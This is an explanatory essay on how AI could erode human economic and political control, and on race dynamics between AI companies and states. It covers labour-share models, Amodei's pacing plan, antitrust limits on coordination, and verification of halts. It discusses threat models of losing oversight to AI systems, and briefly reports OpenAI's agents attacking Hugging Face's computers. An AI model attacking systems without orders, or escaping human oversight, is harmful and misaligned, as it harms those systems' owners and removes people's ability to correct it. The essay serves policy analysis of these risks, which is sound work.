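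If AI takes part in every kind of work, labour's share of income is

*H* / (*Q* + *H*),

where *H* is the computing power needed to replace all human work and *Q* is the computing power that exists. If some jobs stay entirely human, the share is lower still. As *Q* grows, it approaches zero.

This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. If replacing one person takes 10¹⁶, replacing eight billion takes about 10²⁶. Labour's share would then fall to 1% only when computing power reached 10²⁸, ten million times today's level. Computing power has grown about a millionfold since 1980, and at that pace the fall would take about half a century. It would happen much sooner if AI needed less computing power than a brain to do the same work.

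Restrepo also argues that total wages could not fall below their level before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's result, which uses a different baseline. Their workers never earn less than they would with no machines at all, but that is far less than they earn today. Workers who left the AI economy would still need land, tools and energy, which somebody else might own. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the AI economy competes for such resources, though he expects AI to increase the supply of many of them.

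### Why some work may stay human

These models assume that machines will eventually be able to do everything, but several things might delay or prevent that. Drago himself counts tacit knowledge as a barrier to automation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has written down, such as which customer will pay late.

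People may also insist on dealing with other people. Korinek and Suh find that if society chooses to keep enough jobs human, wages can keep rising even when machines could do everything. In a discussion of Restrepo's paper, the podcast hosts behind the newsletter empiricrafting think work with social or physical constraints will probably keep labour's share of income above zero for centuries. Restrepo replies that people can set aside their preference for a human when a machine does the job better. For example, few parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child just because it wasn't human.

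Drago and Laine also object that, although most parents may want a human teacher, somebody has to pay for the school, and a state that does not need educated workers has less reason to.

Human control depends more on which jobs people keep than on how many they keep. A country could employ millions of waiters and musicians while AI ran its courts, army and tax office. Its people would earn wages but have few ways to resist the government.

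### Jobs and productivity so far

AI has so far affected the American economy mainly through spending on AI itself. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist and former White House adviser Jason Furman (2026) estimated the effect using a model that the Federal Reserve uses. He found that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, largely because most of the equipment is imported. Construction and the accompanying stock market boom together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These figures exclude any gain from using AI. Furman sees signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large".

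Federal Reserve economists reached a similar conclusion from evidence available in June. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects on the labour market as "small and somewhat mixed". Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the recent rise in productivity growth probably has older causes.

Job creation was close to zero in 2025, but that does not by itself show that AI is replacing workers. Barr (2026) pointed out in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that the labour force also barely grew, so the economy needed few new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

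The effects differ between occupations. In July Furman told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that AI had begun to disrupt work for young people and in particular industries, but that the disruption had not spread widely. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same outlet that programming might be one affected field. People once predicted that AI would make radiologists useless. Instead, hospitals want more of them now that AI helps each one read more scans. Mihov thinks technology companies that blame AI for layoffs are mostly correcting excessive hiring during and after the pandemic.

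Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity vary more than the evidence does. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, forecasts modest effects over the next decade. American output per hour has grown by 1.6% a year since 2007, down from 2.3% over the previous 60 years. Furman's best guess is that growth will settle at about 2.5%, which would double output per hour in 28 years. Some people in Silicon Valley expect 10%, which would double it in about seven. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026), Ma reports the more optimistic view that firms are starting to benefit after a costly period of learning to use AI.

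Investors are also betting on much larger gains. Wachter and Wachter calculate in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that a boom would have to multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7 to justify the investment planned through 2027. The companies making that investment could be wrong to expect such a boom.

The labour market is still calm, which is good evidence that AI has not yet taken away most people's bargaining power. It is much weaker evidence about the next ten years, because wages also rise at first in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario. Delegation to AI has gone further than the loss of bargaining power, at least inside AI companies, where staff already review only a small share of what their agents do.

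### Whether votes, ownership or taxes could preserve control

People can lose their jobs and still keep political power. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians are careful not to upset them because they vote. But pensioners live in countries where other people work, pay taxes and serve as judges and soldiers, and there has never been a democracy that didn't need people to do these things.

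Norway is the most encouraging example. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that institutions can survive new wealth if they are strong before it arrives. Norway is an imperfect test, because oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue and the country still needs its people for almost everything else.

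Votes also lose much of their value if elected politicians cannot judge what they are deciding. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Elections would continue, but the winners would have little influence over the laws.

Shared ownership could replace wages as a source of income. A fund as large per person as Norway's could pay each citizen about $9,000 a year by spending 3% of its value. Ownership also affects what an AI economy would produce. If the law allows only people to own property, production will serve some people's wishes. Those people might be only a few billionaires, in which case most people would have lost control to them rather than to machines.

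Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of this power could pass to AI systems anyway, because the systems' work would be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee. They also mention Beren Millidge's argument that wealth is poor protection during rapid change. England's landowners were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Taxes could prevent poverty fairly easily if output grew as the models predict. If output rose tenfold, a 10% tax shared equally would give each person as much as the average output per head today. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that such payments would make people dependent on the state at the same time as the state stopped needing them. Workers who strike cost their employer money, but people who live on a state income risk losing it if they protest. Redistribution may therefore leave people with less control,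 even if it gives them enough income.

Some people might accept that bargain. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports that Teslo spoke to an engineer at an AI company who expected human authority to disappear and thought this better than extinction. Teslo objects that people who had given up oversight could not know whether the AI would keep using its power in their interests.

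### Proposals for keeping people's influence

Governments could require human approval for critical decisions and forbid AI systems to own assets. The approval requirement is affordable if it covers few enough decisions. One reviewer could handle the shop agent's 12 most important choices each hour. But someone would have to select those choices, and if the agent did, it would control what the reviewer saw. Kulveit and colleagues see such limits mostly as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that follow it may fall behind those that don't.

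Slowing automation would give investment time to catch up. Korinek and Suh find that this could benefit workers considerably, but society would give up a growing share of its potential output. Reserving only certain jobs for people would sacrifice less output. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers. Reserving military and police jobs as well would keep people in positions where they could refuse orders, but a government planning to abuse its power would be the most likely to repeal the rule.

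Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more capable instead of replacing them, and later to give everyone an AI that serves its user. They would also strengthen democratic institutions, and protect society against AI catastrophes so that governments have less reason to centralise power. The first proposal is difficult because an AI that helps a lawyer today may do her whole job three years from now, and her employer will choose whichever is cheaper. Personal AI systems could represent people in negotiations that move too fast for them, as Kulveit and colleagues also suggest. This would hand another decision to AI, though at least to one that serves the person it represents.

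Restrepo suggests either paying everyone a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. People's control depends more on the form of this support than on its amount. A constitutional right to a share of computing power would be harder to withdraw than a monthly payment that parliament votes on each year, and people could use the computing power to produce things themselves.

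Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that governments should adapt their policies as events unfold, because the scenarios differ so much. To do that, governments need to know which scenario they are in. Wages may rise until shortly before they collapse, so a fall in wages could come too late to serve as a warning. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of GDP goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. Drago and Laine would watch the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which was 11.5% in the average rich country in 2022. They would take a large rise as a sign that governments were coming to depend on companies instead of citizens.

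## Whether races between companies and states leave room for control

Almost every way of keeping AI under control takes time. A company or state that takes this time may fall behind one that doesn't, so each may take less care than it would without competitors.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this problem into a mathematical model:

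1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The AI works with probability *s*, using the winner's level of safety. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when µ is small, a team can gain more by taking risks with safety than by being skilled.

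Suppose there are two teams, *e* and µ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose the same level of safety, *s*, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth *s* more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.01 × *s*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, so it loses 0.01 × ½. Each team therefore gains by lowering its safety whenever *s* is above ½, and both end up at ½, with a 50% chance of disaster. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, with no disaster.

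With *n* teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the same reasoning gives

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that number is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Together they give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's capability |
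|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk always falls when teams feel less enmity toward each other or when skill matters more to winning. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

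Surprisingly, the race in this model becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a strong team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing to its rival. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, for example, the leader chooses a safety of only 0.3. Its rival could overtake it only by taking no precautions, and winning that way would be worth nothing. If *e* is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety of 0.6, because its rival minds losing less.

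In the model, safety can only slow a team down, and each team chooses its safety level once. Real companies choose repeatedly and can respond to their rivals.

### What later models change

How a race affects safety depends partly on who suffers from a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that only the competitor that cut corners loses what it has gained. This is reasonable for an ordinary faulty product, since a company whose AI gives bad legal advice may lose its customers to more careful rivals. But loss of control would harm the careful companies too, so the assumption doesn't fit that case.

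*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when a disaster would harm everyone equally, its size has no effect on the decision to race. Suppose a government can launch a powerful AI today with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and expects that if it waits, a rival will launch one next month with the same chance. The government faces a 20% risk either way, so the risk gives it no reason to wait. But if waiting would cut the risk to 10%, the size of the catastrophe would matter. The result therefore depends on the racers believing that waiting would not reduce the risk.

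Competitors can sustain restraint more easily when they interact repeatedly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms are more likely to slow down when safety research advances faster, when the risk of disaster is higher, and when they put more weight on future profits. But they may race even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop AI.

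In a simpler example, two firms each earn $10 billion a year while both go slowly. If one secretly races, it earns $15 billion a year until the other notices. From then on, both race and each earn $10 billion a year. Each firm values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, and every year of racing carries some chance of disaster.

| Chance of disaster per year of racing | Time until the rival notices | Value of going slowly | Value of racing |
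|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | $100 billion | $58 billion |
| 1% | 1 year | $100 billion | $97 billion |
| 0.5% | 1 year | $100 billion | $101 billion |
| 1% | 2 years | $100 billion | $101 billion |

The firms race when the risk looks small. Yet a 0.5% risk each year adds up to about 5% over ten years, and the public's losses would be much larger than the firms' profits. The last row shows that secrecy can also start a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise reports that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

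This qualifies the earlier finding that it is dangerous for competitors to know about one another. Knowing less may be safer when they can only react to one another, but they have to know what their rivals are doing if they want to restrain them.

### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive companies to neglect safety, but thinks it can also push them to take safety more seriously, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

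In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, safety would then add to a team's score instead of reducing it. This works best for practices that outsiders can see and that barely slow a team down. For example, when Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match it, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). A company would give up far more by matching a long delay.

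Amodei also concedes that the strategy works better for a leading company, although staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that several current employees supported him.

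### The pacing plan of September 2026

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei proposed it on 12 September 2026, a few days after Coxon resigned. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
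3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, beginning with matters in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Evaluators make the other steps possible because they can check whether a company is keeping its promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic took this first step on its own and said the evaluators could publish their findings without its editorial control. But the company redacted key evidence from METR's November assessment, so outsiders can only partly check its pace.

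Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one. Models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to prevent later failures would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks researchers could now make good use of a slowdown, because current models show many of the faults they need to understand.

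Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed his essay within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" means.

### Fourteen days

In November Amodei proposed a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. He calls it a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reactor, and wants it to prevent AI from designing its own successors without human involvement or understanding.

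Anthropic itself will wait only 14 days, as an experiment. It also delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the later start freed staff for security work, and that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much time such measures would gain (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

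| Wait before each new model helps with research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delays are fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that postponing a training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continues. All these figures depend on one model of AI progress and are very uncertain. But if they are roughly right, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, while Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. At that rate, gaining even one year would require a wait of almost six months.

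In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude is absurdly little. If people will lose control after six more generations, he calculates, the waits would give them 84 extra days. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop the car. He also argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do.

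Anthropic argued in June that pausing alone would merely change which company was in front. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this. If five teams know one another's capabilities and the leader drops out, the risk stays at 83%, because on average the second team leads the third by as much as the first led the second. With only two teams, however, the remaining one would have nobody to race and could be completely safe. The effect of one company's withdrawal therefore depends on how many serious competitors remain. The model also leaves out political effects, which matter to Häggström because he wants companies to stop partly to raise awareness. If a leading company gave up its main product, its warnings would be much harder to dismiss as marketing.

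### Whether companies may agree to slow down

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thinks product liability and market pressure already give them enough reason to be careful.

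Sacks's challenge is a fair test of the companies' sincerity, and they could do more without anyone's permission. But liability gives a company little reason to avoid a disaster it could never pay for, and a company that slows down alone doesn't end the race. Sacks also wrote that the easiest solution was "for you to agree not to build it", but such an agreement could be illegal.

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some agreements without considering the reasons for them. Agreements between competitors to limit what they produce are a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares three arrangements:

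- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This raises little legal concern, because there is no agreement.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can order a pause when a model fails a test. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement but may still look like one.
- The companies agree directly to pause. A court might condemn this without considering safety at all.

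Features that would make a pause effective, such as binding commitments, inspections and penalties, could also be used as evidence of an agreement in an antitrust case. A safety argument might not help, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding endangered the public. A company that lost such a case might have to pay three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers have good reason to be cautious. In September 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, as Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports.

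Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate. Senators had already tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Critics suspect that the companies want to keep out smaller rivals, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration shares this suspicion. The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown would suit companies already ahead and could save them money.

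Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from regulators would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments could authorise cooperation on safety without breaching federal antitrust law.

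A federal law that set the same waiting period for every company would avoid most of these problems. Companies obeying it would not need an agreement, and none would fall behind a domestic rival by waiting, but the law would not bind companies in China.

### Why states might race

For states, being ahead may matter more than how far AI has advanced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* models a state's security as its own capability minus its rival's, after multiplying the rival's by a number that reflects the strength of the rivalry. If that number is 1 and both states have a capability of 100, each has a security of 0. If one slows down and reaches only 90, its security falls to −10. If both slow down to 90, their security stays at 0, so an equal slowdown makes neither less secure. But each would gain 10 by secretly returning to 100, and would fear that the other might do the same.

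That calculation leaves out the chance that nobody controls the AI. Suppose each state values winning the race at 10, losing it at −10, a joint halt at 0 and a loss of control at −100. If both race, their haste makes a loss of control more likely. If they avoid that, each has an even chance of winning.

| Risk if one state races | Risk if both race | Best choice if the rival halts | Best choice if the rival races |
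|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | Race (4.5 against 0) | Race (−8 against −14.5) |
| 10% | 15% | Halt (0 against −1) | Race (−15 against −19) |
| 10% | 20% | Halt (0 against −1) | Halt (−19 against −20) |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both halted. In the second row, each state would rather halt if it could be sure the other would, so reliable verification might be enough to stop the race. In the third row, neither would race even if the other did. The numbers are invented, but a modest change in the estimated risk changes the kind of agreement the states need.

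### Keeping a lead over China

Supporters of an American lead think it can provide both safety and security. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that they already have much more computing power than authoritarian states. Amodei adds that the size of this lead limits how much democracies can slow down, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they waited too long. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, a larger lead allows more safety.

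Unlike an agreement, this strategy does not require China to keep any promises. But the United States would have to know the size of its lead and use it for safety, even though each American company has a reason to use it to get ahead of the others. A mandatory waiting period would help counter that incentive. Lifland objects that people need many years to make superintelligence safe, far longer than the present American lead. If the lead were nine months and safety work needed three years, slowing down within the lead would provide only a quarter of the time needed.

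*America First* questions whether China could overtake the United States, because it claims that only one country can currently produce a frontier model. If that is right, the United States could slow down alone for longer than Amodei thinks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a US attempt to extend its lead could prompt China to speed up, leaving less time for safety.

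### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different basis for restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). (Wang then ran the data company Scale AI and is now at Meta.) They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world with AI. A state might begin with cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

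If rivals threaten to destroy each other's dangerous AI projects, they do not have to trust each other, since neither would invest in a project that it expected the other to destroy. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everybody can see, whereas here a state would have to act before the dangerous AI existed, using intelligence about research inside a company. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could estimate the company's speed-up only roughly, and a foreign spy would probably know less.

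States would also have a strong incentive to cheat by hiding research, spreading it over many sites or protecting data centres against attack. They could make mistakes too. If a government had a 2% chance each month of wrongly concluding that its rival was about to succeed, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years would be about 52%. An attack in response to a false alarm could start a war. The threat of sabotage might work better as a reason to accept inspections than as a replacement for them, because inspections would let a state with nothing to hide show that an attack was unnecessary.

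### Why winning might be worthless

Racing to build advanced AI makes sense for a state only if it could control the AI it built. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating, because a technology powerful enough to give one state a decisive advantage could also provoke a war, escape its makers' control or let a few people take over the winning state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly conclude that racing is against a state's own interest, because it sacrifices safety and the benefits of being first may be smaller than they look.

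If states accepted this argument, they would move from the first row of the table above to the second or third. Their incentive to cheat would shrink or disappear, because a state that secretly won the race would be the first to lose control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) therefore suggests that self-interest could lead states towards a moratorium.

The argument works only if both sides believe it. A government that put the risk at 5% instead of 10% would still want to race, and its rival might have to respond. Fear can also make leaders accept risks they recognise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a greater than 10% risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. Racing would also encourage secrecy, so the public might never learn about evidence that could change their minds.

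### A verified international halt

Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This plan has an advantage over Häggström's unconditional stop because it includes a response to a rival that keeps going. But it is riskier for the United States than negotiating first, because China could use the pause to catch up.

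According to the June essay from Anthropic that Felstead discusses, a credible pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would decide.

The checks have to be better when cheating is more profitable. If a state would gain *G* by cheating undetected and lose *L* if inspectors caught it, honesty pays when

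chance of detection > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a government gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if caught, inspectors need to catch one cheat in three to deter it. If the gain is 1,000, because the government expects the winner to dominate the world, they need to catch 98%. Governments that expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would therefore need almost perfect verification, but they would need very little if they were convinced that nobody could control it.

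Large data centres are fairly easy to find, because they need a lot of electricity and thousands of specialised chips. The work inside them is harder to check. The same chips can serve customers or train a more capable model, and a model's weights fit on a few disks. Inspectors with access like METR's could look at that work, but a state would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into laboratories that also do military research.

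*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that computing power keeps growing while an agreement is in force. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and better chips and algorithms cut that number to a third every year. After five years a state would need only about 410 chips, which would fit in an ordinary building. An agreement that limited only large data centres would gradually stop working, so a lasting agreement would also have to limit research on chips and algorithms, which is much easier to hide than a large data centre.

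Smaller agreements are more realistic for now. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be hard to verify, but both governments have good reason to fear terrorists getting such weapons, so neither would gain much by cheating. The Toda Peace Institute warns against leaving other countries out, since they are less likely to cooperate with rules written by a few rich democracies.

### Where governments stand

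President Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Under the Accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. These deadlines do not themselves slow anyone down, but auditors could make a later limit on the pace of AI development easier to enforce.

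The White House also took steps in September, around a Chinese state visit, to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent some false alarms. If American AI agents attacked Chinese computers the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered it. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe them, because a hotline does not let either side inspect the other.

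The United States is trying to preserve its lead by restricting China's access to chips. Since 19 November, American rules have required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used such data centres abroad to get round earlier controls. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to these data centres entirely.

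Amodei wants to keep these controls while seeking agreements with China. The controls could give American companies more time to work on safety, and the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections. But a halt that kept both countries at their current levels would leave China behind, so China has little reason to accept one unless it fears losing control of AI more than it fears an American lead.
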